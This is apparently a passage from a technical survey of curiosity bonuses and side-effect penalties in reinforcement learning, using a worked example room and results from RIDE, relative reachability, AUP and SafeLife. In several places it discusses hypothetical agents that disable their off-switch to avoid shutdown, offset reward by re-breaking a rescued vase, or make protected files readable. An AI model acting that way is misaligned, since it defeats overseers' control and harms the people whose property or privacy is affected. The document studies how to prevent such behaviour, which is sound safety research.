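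### Impact without touching anything

Parisi and colleagues also tested C-BET in Habitat, a simulator of realistic indoor scenes. Their agent could only move forward 0.25 metres or turn 10° left or right. It could not open, lift or break anything, so all the novelty it found was observation-seeking. C-BET still covered about twice as much of the practice apartment as the other methods did, and visited more than twice as many states in new scenes.

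In *Focus on Impact*, Bigazzi, Landi and colleagues (2021) applied RIDE's formula to indoor navigation with the same three actions. They describe impact as the effect of the agent's actions on the environment, but measure it as the difference between two consecutive observations. Because exact counts are of little use with camera images, they replaced N(s′) with either the number of visits to the agent's square on a grid of positions or a pseudo-count from a density model of images.

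To find out what the impact term contributed, they also trained agents with the same estimates but set the numerator to 1. The table gives the average area, in square metres, that agents saw and mapped correctly in 1,000 steps in unfamiliar buildings. Each average comes from five runs.

| Estimate of N(s′) | Area seen, count only | Area seen, with impact | Area mapped, count only | Area mapped, with impact |
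|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of positions | 194.8 | 190.0 | 144.3 | 168.6 |
| Density model of images | 172.4 | 212.0 | 140.2 | 174.2 |

The impact term increased the correctly mapped area by 17% with the grid and 24% with the density model. It also increased the area seen, but only with the density model. Bigazzi and colleagues then put the agent trained with the "impact" reward on a real robot, which explored without bumping into obstacles.

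The choice of estimate would matter if such a robot gained an arm. Bigazzi and colleagues point out that the density model could also suit tasks in which the agent alters its environment, whereas the grid works only if a state is a location. With the grid, breaking a vase would not make any position new again, but the numerator would still reward the agent for the change in its view.

### Why designers want agents to interfere

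The main argument for these bonuses is that an agent can reach many useful states only after making an ordinary physical change. *Learning to Solve Tasks with Exploring Prior Behaviours* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that has seen a demonstration of lifting an object out of an open drawer, but finds the drawer shut during training. The demonstration does not show how to open the drawer, and the robot receives no task reward until it opens the drawer and picks up the object.

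Zhu and colleagues combine a prediction-error bonus with an impact bonus like RIDE's. They argue that the impact bonus, unlike the prediction error, does not fade with training. This may be partly because they scale the impact bonus by a running average of the feature distances, which offsets any general shrinkage in those distances. A separate classifier guides the agent towards states in the demonstration. The combined method outperformed the alternatives in three navigation tasks and one pick-and-place task. In the pick-and-place task, the demonstration covered placing an object but not grasping or lifting it. These results support rewarding both kinds of exploration but do not isolate the contribution of the impact bonus.

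Contact can also provide information. *Object Pose Estimation through Dexterous Touch* describes robot hands that work out an object's position and orientation by feeling it. The 2025 method rewards accurate estimates and the number of fingers in contact, and it gives a larger bonus for touching places the fingers have rarely visited. The reward for contact is the same whether a light touch leaves the object in place or a firmer one moves it.

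More interaction does not guarantee better results. In *Learning to Think and Explore in 3D World* (2026), a reward of 0.05 per interaction raised average interactions per episode from 5.1–6.3 to 9.4–10.1. Accuracy improved on all three held-out benchmarks but fell by 0.3–2.3% on the training domains. The reward is meant to encourage evidence-gathering, so an interaction need not alter an object. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) construct one simple environment in which an agent can maximise particular count-based, prediction-error, empowerment or information-gain rewards and still acquire less information than it could have.

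### When the change is unwelcome

Raileanu and Rocktäschel recognise that RIDE may attract an agent to large changes that nobody wants. They tested this in a grid with moving obstacles, where the agent earned a large bonus for chasing the obstacles but lost 1 point if it hit one, which also ended the episode. The agent still learnt to avoid them. This shows that a task reward can outweigh the bonus when it penalises the harm. The example room has no such penalty. Raileanu and Rocktäschel leave the problem of distinguishing desirable from undesirable impact to future work.

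Parisi and colleagues warn that dangerous states or harmful objects in an environment may still arouse an agent's curiosity during practice. They write that a self-driving car, for example, cannot run over pedestrians out of curiosity. Their method makes the problem more persistent because it carries the practised behaviour into the task. The agent chooses actions by adding two sets of scores, one learnt in practice, which stays fixed, and one learnt from the task reward. If the task gives the agent no reason to leave vases alone, the agent may keep favouring whatever changes it learnt to make in practice. Parisi and colleagues suggest gradually reducing the weight of the practice scores when exploration conflicts with the task.

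### Objects and skills since 2025

Recent work on objects often rewards something narrower than change, or does not modify the reward. *CDE* (Concept-Driven Exploration, unrelated to the language-model method of the same name) trains a network to reconstruct the outline of a target object in a robot's camera image. The reconstruction error is the bonus, so the robot seeks unfamiliar states in which the object is present. It can earn this bonus by moving the object or by looking at it from a new angle.

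Shen, Chuck and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Object Manipulation from Scratch via Contrastive Interaction*, change the training data instead. Their model divides the state into the part the robot controls directly, such as a paddle, and a target, such as a puck. The robot's actions don't affect the target until the two interact. Contact is rare in the data but determines where the target goes afterwards, so the program selects training examples from around moments of contact more often. It gives the most weight to examples in which the distance between robot and target is close to a chosen contact distance. This improved performance by about 19.8% on average in simulation and raised the success rate of a real air-hockey robot from 25% to 60%.

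This method gives the robot no bonus for contact. Instead, the robot learns more from the contacts that occur while it pursues its goals, so it has less reason to disturb unrelated objects. The goals still require it to move things, and the experiments did not measure side effects.

Agents don't always need a special reward for change to learn to make changes. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) compared 24 intrinsic objectives within the same learning system. In Craftax, a game in which players gather resources and craft tools, the best agent practised without a task and then reached 51% of the score of an agent trained on the task. A simple prediction-error bonus did particularly well, while many methods based on empowerment or skill discovery did no better than random exploration. Keller and colleagues suspect that those methods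 work poorly with images because they have to estimate mutual information.

Later bonuses for generated worlds also reward changes, without targeting them specifically. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) describes two of them. E3B uses features from an inverse model, as RIDE does, but rewards observations that differ from the others in the episode. According to the paper, this is roughly an episodic count of positions in simple navigation tasks. In the example room, the features would also encode the vases, so breaking one could make familiar positions count as new. NovelD rewards an increase in RND novelty from one state to the next if the agent has not yet visited the new state in that episode. If every state with a broken vase were equally unfamiliar, the agent would earn this bonus when it broke the vase but not for walking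 around afterwards.

Skill discovery, the approach behind DIAYN, gives agents a different reason to change things. It typically rewards an agent with the mutual information between the skill it is using and the state it reaches. If the final state identifies the skill, an agent that only walks around the example room can have ten distinguishable skills and earn up to log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. If it also uses the drawer, it can reach 20 states and earn up to 4.3 bits. If it breaks vases too, it can reach 320 states and earn up to 8.3 bits.

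*Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* (2025) would probably create a similar incentive, since it rewards each skill for reaching states that the other skills have not explored. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) gives the designer more control by splitting the state into chosen parts, each with its own weight. A designer could reward variety in the robot's position and leave out the vases. The agent would then have no incentive to break them or to avoid breaking them. The paper also notes that attempts to make skill discovery safer often reduce variety or are harder to scale.

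Other researchers have begun to separate wanted from unwanted changes, as Raileanu and Rocktäschel proposed. *COLLIE* (2026) describes methods that guide skills towards preferred regions of the state space or encourage them to match human values, though someone still has to supply the preference. In the example room, a designer could prefer the 20 states in which every vase is whole. The agent could then earn up to 4.3 bits for using the drawer and moving around without breaking anything.

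## What impact penalties charge for looking and for changing

A designer who wants a curious agent not to break the vases can adjust the curiosity bonus, or keep the bonus and restrict the damage. The second approach predates most of these bonuses. Early work banned certain changes outright, and later work penalized them. Each method also sets a penalty for observing, which may be zero.

### Constraints that forbid a change or require its repair

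In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) imagine a software agent that is told to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable files. To prevent this, they propose two kinds of constraint for an agent that plans a sequence of actions in advance.

*Dont-disturb* applies at every step. If a condition holds at the start, no action in the plan may make it false. *Restore* applies only at the end, so the agent may violate the condition along the way if it puts things right before it finishes. Let W₀ be the world before the plan, and Wⱼ the world after step j of n:

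dont-disturb(C): if C holds in W₀, it holds in Wⱼ for every j from 1 to n

restore(C): if C holds in W₀, it holds in Wₙ, unless the goal itself requires C to be false

Dont-disturb takes priority over the user's request, and the request takes priority over restore. The agent refuses to free disk space if the only way is to delete a protected file, but it will leave a file uncompressed if it can't do its job otherwise. Neither constraint requires the agent to repair anything that was already wrong when it started.

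The planner looks for other options before it refuses. In the disk example, the constraint protects every file that has no copy on tape, so the planner can add a step to copy a file to tape before deleting it. For restore, it first finds a plan that achieves the goal, then adds steps to clean up. This can fail if an action in the first plan makes a mess that can't be cleaned up, even though a tidier action would have worked. Weld and Etzioni did not encounter this problem in the cases they investigated, and they note that most actions in software and kitchens are reversible.

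In the example room, a designer could apply dont-disturb to each vase being whole and restore to the drawer being shut. The agent could then never break a vase, however large its novelty bonus, but it could walk around, read the dial and open the drawer, as long as it shut the drawer before finishing.

The method depends on the strong assumptions that the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, that it is the only cause of change, and that its actions have predictable results. Such an agent has nothing to find out and needs no sensing actions, so Weld and Etzioni did not have to decide how heavily to penalize them.

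### Charging for the difference from a baseline

A strict ban is too rigid when a task requires some damage. Making an omelette means breaking eggs, an example that appears both in Weld and Etzioni's paper and in later work on penalties. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that an agent under a rule never to make its starting state unreachable could not make the omelette, however high the reward. They subtract a penalty instead:

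total reward = task reward − λ × d(current state, baseline state)

The *deviation measure* d quantifies how far the current state is from a baseline, and the weight λ sets the size of the penalty for that deviation. A high reward for making an omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, while the small gain from a shorter route does not outweigh the penalty for breaking a vase. If the agent also receives a novelty bonus, the outcome depends on that bonus's weight too.

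The simplest deviation measure is a *state difference*, which counts the items in the world part that differ from the baseline. In the example room, the items are the drawer and the four vases. Reading the dial adds 0 to the count, while opening the drawer and breaking a vase each add 1. Walking also adds 0 because the measure leaves out the agent's position.

The designer also has to choose the baseline. If it is the starting state, which is the obvious choice, the agent can be penalized for changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues describe a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. An agent penalized for every irreversible departure from the starting state has a reason to take the sushi off the belt so that nobody can eat it.

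The inaction baseline removes this incentive, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, but it creates another. Suppose a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt, and the agent earns a reward for saving it. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays whole. It can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*.

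The *stepwise inaction baseline* compares the result of each action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that step. The agent then receives one penalty for saving the vase, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by destroying it later.

Comparing only the next state would miss delayed effects, such as when the agent puts a vase on a belt that will drop it two steps later. Krakovna and colleagues therefore also compare how both situations would develop if the agent did nothing from then on. They acknowledge that doing nothing can be a poor standard. For example, if a car on a winding road would crash without steering, measuring the penalty against inaction may not penalize the driver for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

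The baseline matters even in the example room, where nothing moves by itself. With state difference and the inaction baseline, an open drawer adds a penalty of 1 at every step until the agent shuts it. With the stepwise baseline, the agent receives a penalty of 1 for opening the drawer, none for leaving it open, and another 1 for shutting it, so its total penalty is lower if it leaves the drawer open.

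### Relative reachability: charging for lost possibilities

The state difference penalty is the same for an open drawer as for a broken vase. A penalty can distinguish the two by measuring what the agent can still do. Let R(x; y) be the *reachability* of state y from state x. In a deterministic world, the undiscounted version of R is 1 if the agent can get from x to y in any number of steps and 0 otherwise. The discounted version is γ raised to the number of steps on the shortest route, where γ is slightly below 1.

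A penalty based only on whether the agent can still reach the baseline state would not discourage it from breaking more vases after the first. Once the agent had broken one vase in the example room, it could never return to the starting state. With the inaction baseline, it would receive the maximum penalty from then on, so breaking the other three vases would add nothing to the penalty.

*Relative reachability* avoids this by averaging over all states S:

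d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

For every state s, the formula measures how much harder s is to reach from the current state than from the baseline. States that have become easier to reach count as zero.

At the start, the agent can reach all 320 states. The first vase is whole in half of them, so breaking it makes those 160 states unreachable, and the penalty is 160/320 = 0.5. Breaking the second vase makes another 80 states unreachable.

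| What the agent does | State difference | Undiscounted relative reachability |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the dial | 0 | 0 |
| Opens the drawer | 1 | 0 |
| Breaks the first vase | 1 | 0.5 |
| Breaks the second vase | a further 1 | a further 0.25 |
| Breaks the third vase | a further 1 | a further 0.125 |
| Breaks the fourth vase | a further 1 | a further 0.0625 |

A curious agent can therefore play with the drawer without penalty under relative reachability but not under state difference. Relative reachability also makes the penalty for each broken vase half that for the one before, because fewer states remain to lose. An owner who values all four vases equally would find the penalty for the last one much too low.

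Discounting introduces a small penalty for reversible acts. With γ = 0.99 and the stepwise baseline, opening the drawer puts every state with a shut drawer one step further away, which adds a penalty of just under 0.005. Moving to a neighbouring cell adds at most 0.01, since it puts no state more than one step further away. The agent is still not penalised for reading the dial, only for walking to it.

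Krakovna and colleagues tested the measures with a simple learning agent in small grid worlds, with 20 runs for each combination of measure and baseline. They scored the desired behaviour 1 and the undesired behaviour 0. The agent never saw this score, but the researchers used it to choose λ separately for each penalty and world, so the results show each penalty at its best. In the third world, the agent had to push a box out of its way. It could push the box to the side or take a shorter route that pushed it into a corner, from which it could never be recovered. The table gives the results for discounted relative reachability.

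| World | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | 0 | near 1 | near 1 |
| Vase on a belt | 0.98 | good | 0 | good |
| Box | 0 | near 1 | near 1 | near 1 |

In two of the three worlds, a badly chosen baseline made the agent behave worse than it did with no penalty. With the inaction baseline, the undiscounted version of the penalty did not lead to offsetting, because taking the vase off the belt was reversible and incurred no penalty.

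The box example shows why it matters how many states an action makes unreachable. Strictly speaking, both routes are irreversible, because even after pushing the box to the side and back, the agent ends up on the other side of it. A penalty based only on the reachability of the baseline state gave both routes the maximum penalty, and the agent took the shorter one. Relative reachability penalizes pushing the box into the corner more heavily because it makes more states unreachable.

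The exact calculation requires the reachability between every pair of states, and even the example room has 102,400 pairs. Krakovna and colleagues consider this intractable beyond grid worlds and suggest using a set of representative states instead.

### Attainable utility preservation: charging for changed abilities

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) measures how well the agent could do at other tasks. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary tasks in addition to its real one. For each auxiliary task i, the value Qᵢ(s, a) is the most discounted reward the agent could expect at that task if it took action a now and then did its best. Writing ∅ for the no-op, the penalty is

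penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the agent maximises

total reward = task reward − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The division makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards. The agent is penalized whenever an action makes it better or worse at the auxiliary tasks than doing nothing would, but it does not pursue those tasks.

The tasks can be random. Breaking a vase interferes with every objective that involves vases, so a penalty based on random tasks may capture the damage even if none of them is what the designer wanted. Relative reachability is close to a special case of this approach that uses one task for reaching each state and penalizes only losses in the ability to reach them.

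Penalizing gains is less intuitive than penalizing losses, since nobody objects to an agent becoming more capable of doing what they want. Turner and colleagues justify it with the example of an agent that expects someone to turn it off unless it intervenes. By disabling the off-switch, the agent keeps its ability to do almost every task, which is a large gain compared with doing nothing. A penalty for losses alone would not discourage this.

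AUP was tested in five small worlds. In each, the agent could cause one side effect: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, returning a rescued vase to a conveyor belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to someone.

| Agent | Worlds where it failed |
|---|---|
| AUP | none |
| No penalty | crate, person, off-switch |
| AUP that charges only for losses | off-switch |
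| AUP with the inaction baseline | vase |
| AUP with the starting-state baseline | off-switch, pallet |
| AUP without a model for looking ahead | off-switch |
| Relative reachability | off-switch, vase |

Relative reachability was tested here with the inaction baseline. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and also penalized gains in ability. The table is therefore better evidence about those two choices than about which abilities to measure. AUP used 30 random auxiliary tasks by default, but five were enough to protect the crate.

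Impact penalties can also penalize looking indirectly. When Turner and colleagues gave less weight to the distant future, the penalty for movement became substantial, because the auxiliary values then depended heavily on the agent's immediate surroundings. An agent that has to move to see something would incur this penalty even if seeing it carried no penalty of its own.

### AUP in SafeLife

These worlds had only dozens of states, while SafeLife, a test suite based on the Game of Life, has billions. Cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours, and an agent moves among them, creating and destroying cells for reward. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) called for more research before anyone applied relative reachability or AUP to such large, changing worlds.

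*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) adapted AUP to SafeLife with a single auxiliary task. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a network learnt to compress the agent's observations into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning to obtain that reward before training on the real task with the penalty.

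Green cells did not affect the task reward, so damage to them counted as a side effect. The researchers scored it by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with where they would have been if the agent had never acted. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty. The last column describes an agent that was penalized for cells that differed from their initial values. This penalty is a form of state difference with the starting-state baseline.

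| Task | AUP's side effects | AUP's task reward | State-difference agent compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | higher | also few side effects, lower reward |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | similar | fewer side effects, lower reward |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower | fewer side effects, lower reward |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% | usually no reward at all |

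State difference protected green cells well in the first three tasks, partly because those worlds were static and its penalty closely matched the score. It failed in the fourth task, where much of the change did not come from the agent.

AUP's results varied between sets of levels. In a separate set of runs on the first task, the default version caused just over half the side effects of the agent with no penalty, compared with 28% in the main experiment. The researchers tested agents on their training levels. When each training episode used a new level, side effects tended to increase, although AUP still caused fewer than the agent with no penalty. Raising λ too far made the agent stop moving.

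Turner and colleagues observed that the AUP agent could move crates and put them back with little penalty, whereas the state-difference agent was more constrained. They also proved a limit on the penalty for reversible changes. If the agent can move between two states in at most k steps in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the value of any task differs between the two states by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a task can be worth up to 100. A change that takes one step to undo can shift that value by at most 1, one that takes ten steps by at most 9.6, and an irreversible change by as much as 100.

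The penalty affects what the agent eventually learns to do, but the agent can still make harmful mistakes during training. In SafeLife, the agent took its first 100,000 steps at random, and the penalty weight λ started at a hundredth of its final value. A curious agent in a real room may do most of its damage at this stage.

*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) also uses SafeLife to study side effects beyond simple grid worlds. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends AUP by replacing its task values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusting λ while the system runs, whereas the original AUP requires the designer to fix λ in advance. It offers guarantees on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes after a finite amount of data.

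### Whether AUP charges for knowledge

The published formulas assume an agent that sees the full state. Such an agent already knows the dial's reading, so looking at the dial changes nothing and incurs no penalty. To find how much AUP would penalize an agent that has something to learn, one can calculate the values over the agent's beliefs about the state, as Kaelbling and colleagues do for the tiger problem.

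Suppose one auxiliary task gives a reward of 1 for entering the dial's reading on a keypad, and the agent gets only one try. The agent stands where it can read the dial and use the keypad, and each action takes one step. If it reads the dial now, it can enter the code on the next step, for a value of 0.99. If it does nothing now, it can read the dial on the next step and enter the code on the step after that, for a value of 0.99² = 0.9801. Looking changes the attainable value by 0.0099.

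Suppose the dial is about to go dark permanently. An agent that does nothing will have to guess among eight readings, so its attainable value is 0.99/8 = 0.12375. Looking raises that value by about 0.87.

For comparison, a second task could give a reward of 1 for locking the drawer while it is shut, and a third could give a reward of 1 for handing over a particular vase in one piece. The agent again stands where it can do either.

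| What the agent does | Value after the act | Value after doing nothing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the dial, which it could also read later | 0.99 | 0.9801 | 0.0099 |
| Reads the dial at the only opportunity | 0.99 | 0.12375 | 0.86625 |
| Opens the drawer | 0.9801 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| Breaks the vase | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The agent receives the same impact penalty for a look it could repeat as for opening a drawer it could shut again. The penalty for taking a last chance to look is almost as large as the penalty for breaking a vase, even though looking changes nothing in the room.

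Scaling can make the result stranger. If the code is the only auxiliary task, the last-chance look has a scaled penalty of 0.86625/0.12375 = 7, because the agent could achieve so little without looking. With all three auxiliary tasks, the penalty falls to 0.41, compared with 0.47 for breaking the vase.

AUP penalizes looking only if the agent could use what it learns. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 if the dial reads 3. The agent can't alter the reading, so its expected reward is 1/8 whether it looks or not, and the penalty is zero. This result depends on averaging over the possible readings before measuring the change. If a program measured the change after each possible reading and then took the average, the penalty would be about 0.22, since the expected reward would rise to 1 or fall to 0.

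The penalty for looking also depends on counting gains. Reading the dial only improves the agent's prospects, so a version that penalized only losses would not penalize either look and would still give a penalty of 0.99 for the vase. But that version also failed the off-switch test, so a designer cannot get both unpenalized looking and protection for the off-switch just by choosing whether to count gains.

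Alexander Turner, who developed AUP, addresses the question informally in a discussion under his post *Attainable Utility Theory*. A reader gives the example of a taxi driver who learns a passenger's destination, and considers this impactful because it changes everything the driver is about to do. Turner disagrees because the driver doesn't mind where the passenger is going, so the address doesn't affect how well the driver can get what they want, and hearing it "just feels like learning something". In his view, people feel an impact when they change their beliefs about how well they can achieve their goals.

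By this standard, some knowledge has an impact, but knowledge is not an impact in itself. The calculation for the dial is consistent with this. The driver expects to hear the address eventually, so this case resembles the dial that stays lit. If the driver had only one chance to hear it, missing it could mean losing the fare. Turner was also explaining what feels important to a person, which does not settle what an artificial agent should be penalized for.

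His earlier post *Towards a New Impact Measure* suggests that its measure would penalise gaining useful knowledge. It defines tasks over the agent's history of actions and observations, so what the agent has seen can affect what it is able to achieve. It also counts any improvement in the ability to pursue a wide range of goals as an impact, and learning something broadly useful would improve that ability.

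The same post describes an agent that thinks a person will probably leave it running, then sees the person getting ready to turn it off. The agent now expects to achieve much less, but it gets no penalty, because it would have seen the same thing by doing nothing. From then on, it compares its actions with a world in which it is about to be off. AUP therefore treats information that would arrive anyway differently from information the agent acts to get.

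None of this is a test. Turner and colleagues only speculated in 2019 that a few relevant auxiliary tasks would make an agent cautious when it cannot see everything, and the SafeLife paper states that nobody had yet evaluated AUP in partially observable worlds. With random auxiliary tasks, the penalty might not reflect what the agent learns at all. If none of the tasks rewards an action whose success depends on the dial, reading it adds no penalty.

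### Harm by reading alone

Leaving observation unpenalized can be undesirable. Suppose the dial shows the code to someone's safe, or a screen shows a patient's test result, and the agent reads it and leaves everything in place. The state difference and undiscounted relative reachability penalties are both 0, and an information-gain bonus still rewards the agent for the 3 bits it gains. The novelty is entirely observation-seeking, yet the person concerned may object to it more than to a broken vase.

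If the agent later empties the safe, all three penalties can count the missing contents as impact. They have less to measure when the harm is the reading itself, or when someone else acts on information the agent shares.

Weld and Etzioni imagine a dont-disturb constraint which says that all of one user's files are read-protected. The agent must not make a protected file readable, but it has no duty to protect a file that is already readable at the start. This rule can easily miss its purpose because it covers the permissions on files, not the act of reading them. An agent could open an unprotected file and copy its contents into its own memory without changing any permission.

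AUP can penalize such a reading, but because Turner uses the agent's own abilities as a stand-in for what people can achieve, the penalty reflects how much the agent gains when it should reflect how much the owner minds. A file that somebody has carelessly left open will probably still be open at the next step, so reading it is like reading the dial that stays lit, and the change in value is only 0.0099. The penalty becomes large only if the owner is about to lock the file.

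The designer could instead add a fact to the world part that records whether the agent has read the dial. This doubles the number of states to 640. Reading then becomes irreversible, because the agent cannot undo having looked. The first look puts 320 of the 640 states out of reach, so undiscounted relative reachability charges 0.5, as much as for the first vase in the original room. State difference charges 1. A don't-disturb constraint on the same fact would prevent the agent from looking at all.

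If the designer added such a fact for everything the agent might read, the penalty for glancing at a clock or a street sign would be as large as the penalty for invading someone's privacy. To avoid that, someone has to list which information is private.

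## How a system can tell looking from changing

The calculations for the example room use a complete description that already separates the agent's cell from the drawer and the vases. But a robot with a camera receives only images, and a software agent only the output of its commands, so the system needs some way to detect changes to the world part before a designer can reward or penalize them. It can use a hand-written list of variables, differences between views, learned features, a comparison with doing nothing, or labels on the actions themselves.

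### A list written by hand

The designer can list which variables describe the agent and which describe everything else. The program compares the full state before and after a step, ignores the agent's variables, and reports every other variable that changed. For the example room, the list puts the cell in x and the drawer, vases and dial in w.

Marino, Gupta and colleagues (2019) used a split of this kind in *Hierarchical RL Using an Ensemble of Proprioceptive Periodic Policies*, with simulated ants and humanoids. Proprioceptive variables, such as joint angles, describe the body itself. A low-level policy received only these variables and earned a reward for changing the others. In a maze, the obvious way to earn that reward is to walk, because the body's position is not one of the proprioceptive variables. The split suits navigation, but a program that used it to detect side effects would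 report one at almost every step.

A list also fails without warning if it is incomplete. If the designer leaves out the rug, the system won't register a change when the agent drags it across the room. Even a complete list doesn't identify what caused a change, so the moving hands of a clock would trigger a report even while the agent stood still.

### Differences between views

If the program has no list of variables, it can compare the agent's observations before and after a step. Let x and w be the agent part and world part before the step, and x′ and w′ the same parts afterwards. For observations made of numbers, the difference between the two views is the sum of two terms:

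movement term = O(x′, w) − O(x, w)

alteration term = O(x′, w′) − O(x′, w)

The program measures only the total change in the image, which combines the effects of the robot's own movement with changes in the world. Suppose a step forward changes 300 of the 1,000 pixels in a camera image, and a vase breaking in the far corner changes 20. Any threshold low enough to detect the vase will also flag the step. Joining several views into a panorama, as C-BET does, removes the effect of turning but not of walking. Counting changed pixels also misses changes outside the camera's view, such as a vase the robot knocks over behind it.

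A robot can make the movement term zero by returning to the same place. For example, it photographs a room from the doorway, does its work, then returns to the doorway and takes a second photograph. If the lighting and camera settings are the same, any difference between the photographs comes from w. But the robot can compare them only after it has finished the work, and the comparison doesn't show which action caused a difference or reveal changes hidden from the doorway.

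A robot with a three-dimensional map of the room can compute how the room would look from its new position if nothing had changed, then compare that view with the camera's image. The comparison isolates the alteration term at every step, although an error in the map will look like a change in the room.

### Features that actions affect

A program can also use a record of observations and actions to learn which features help identify the agent's actions, as ICM's inverse model does. It then attributes changes in these features to the agent. In principle, this filters out changes such as the movement of a clock's hands or falling leaves.

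But an agent's actions affect its own position more than anything else, so position will be among the features. The method separates what the agent controls from what it does not, whereas the split between x and w separates the agent from its surroundings. A designer who wants to detect side effects would still have to remove the agent's position and sensors from the features by hand.

The features can also miss damage. The network needs only enough information to identify the action, and the agent's body may supply it. If the camera can see the robot's arm swing, the swing alone shows that the robot pushed something, so the features need not record whether the vase broke. They can also miss rare events, because those contribute little to training.

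### A comparison with doing nothing

A program can also apply the idea behind the stepwise inaction baseline, by predicting the world part with and without the action and taking the difference:

effect = ŵ(s, a) − ŵ(s, ∅)

Here ŵ(s, a) is the model's prediction of the next world part if the agent takes action a in state s, and ŵ(s, ∅) is its prediction for the no-op. The clock hands move in both predictions, so their movement cancels out. Walking leaves no difference either, because the model predicts only w.

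The accuracy of this estimate depends on the model. If the model was trained without any examples of pushing, it may give a vase the same chance of breaking whether or not the agent pushes it. The predicted effect of the push is then zero, even when the agent is about to break a vase for the first time. This is a particular problem for curious agents, since many novelty bonuses send them to places where the model has little data.

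Random events cause false alarms if the program compares two simulated outcomes. Suppose a flickering lamp is on with probability 1/2 at any moment. The lamp's state will differ between two independent simulations half the time, even if the agent does nothing to it. The program can avoid this by comparing probabilities, which are 1/2 in both cases, or by using the same random numbers in both simulations.

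After the step, the program can replace ŵ(s, a) with what actually happened. It then needs to model only what would have happened if it had done nothing. That model is trivial in the example room, but in a busy office it would have to predict what everyone else was about to do.

The table shows what each method reports when it works as intended, assuming that the list and the no-op comparison can use the whole world part and the other two methods can use only what the agent sees.

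| Event | Hand-written list | View difference | Learned features | No-op comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent walks to the next cell | no change | change | change | no change |
| A clock hand moves by itself | change | change | no change | no change |
| The agent breaks a vase in view | change | change | change | change |
| The agent breaks a vase out of view | change | no change | no change | change |

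The no-op comparison gives the right answer in all four cases, but it is also the most demanding, because the system needs both a hand-made or learned description of w and a good model of how w develops.

### Effects with labels

A designer can instead label what each action does, so that the system knows this before trying it. Researchers developed this approach in the 1990s for the Internet Softbot, a program that carried out users' requests by issuing Unix commands and using online services. *An Approach to Planning with Incomplete Information* (Etzioni, Hanks and colleagues, 1992) presented the planning language UWL. *Representing Sensing Actions* (Golden and Weld, 1996) followed it with SADL, the Sensory Action Description Language.

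Golden explains in *Leap Before You Look* that SADL follows UWL in dividing effects into *cause* effects, which change the world, and *observe* effects, which only give information about it. In *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994) make the same division in their planner, XII, where an observational effect changes only the planner's model of the world. Listing the files in a directory has observational effects. Compressing a file has a causal effect, and afterward the planner doesn't know the file's length until it measures the file again.

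The labels apply to effects rather than to whole actions, so one action can have both types of effect. This avoids the problem that Kaelbling and colleagues raised about dividing actions into those that change the world and those that gain information. For example, dialing a number on a safe may open it and also reveals whether the number was right.

Goals need labels too, because a goal that specifies only what the agent should know at the end can be met by changing the world instead of observing it. Suppose a user asks the softbot to find out which files are in a directory. It could list the files, but it could also delete them all. As Golden and colleagues point out, deleting every file gives complete information about the directory's contents, whatever the agent knew before.

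SADL has three annotations for goals that bear on this problem:

| Annotation | What the agent must do |
|---|---|
| satisfy(P) | Make sure that P is true at the end and know that it is, by any available means |
| initially(P) | Know by the end whether P was true when it received the goal |
| hands-off(P) | Leave P unchanged |

The agent cannot achieve an *initially* goal by changing P, because the change would obscure what P was before. Once it has found out what P was, it may change it. In Golden's example, the agent must find the file currently named "paper.tex" and rename it "kr.tex". An *initially* goal can identify the file by its old name, and a *satisfy* goal can specify the new one. The two together can also express a request to leave things tidy, much like Weld and Etzioni's restore constraint.

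Golden describes *hands-off* only as a goal that prohibits the agent from changing the fact in question. He does not say that it was invented to stop the planner from faking a search, for example by renaming some other file "paper.tex" and reporting that it had found the file. *Initially* already rules out that trick, since renaming a file now cannot affect what its name was when the user made the request. *Hands-off* is stricter because it also prohibits changes after the agent has looked. In this respect it resembles the dont-disturb constraint. Neither *initially* nor *hands-off* protects facts that the goal does not mention.

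### When a correct label is not enough

An action with only observational effects may still require a change before the agent can use it. In XII, the command that lists a directory requires the directory to be readable and to be the one the agent is working in. Both conditions are annotated *satisfy*, so the planner may bring them about. If it has a command that changes permissions, it could make a protected directory readable to list it. The plan would then change the world, even though the listing command is correctly labeled as observational.

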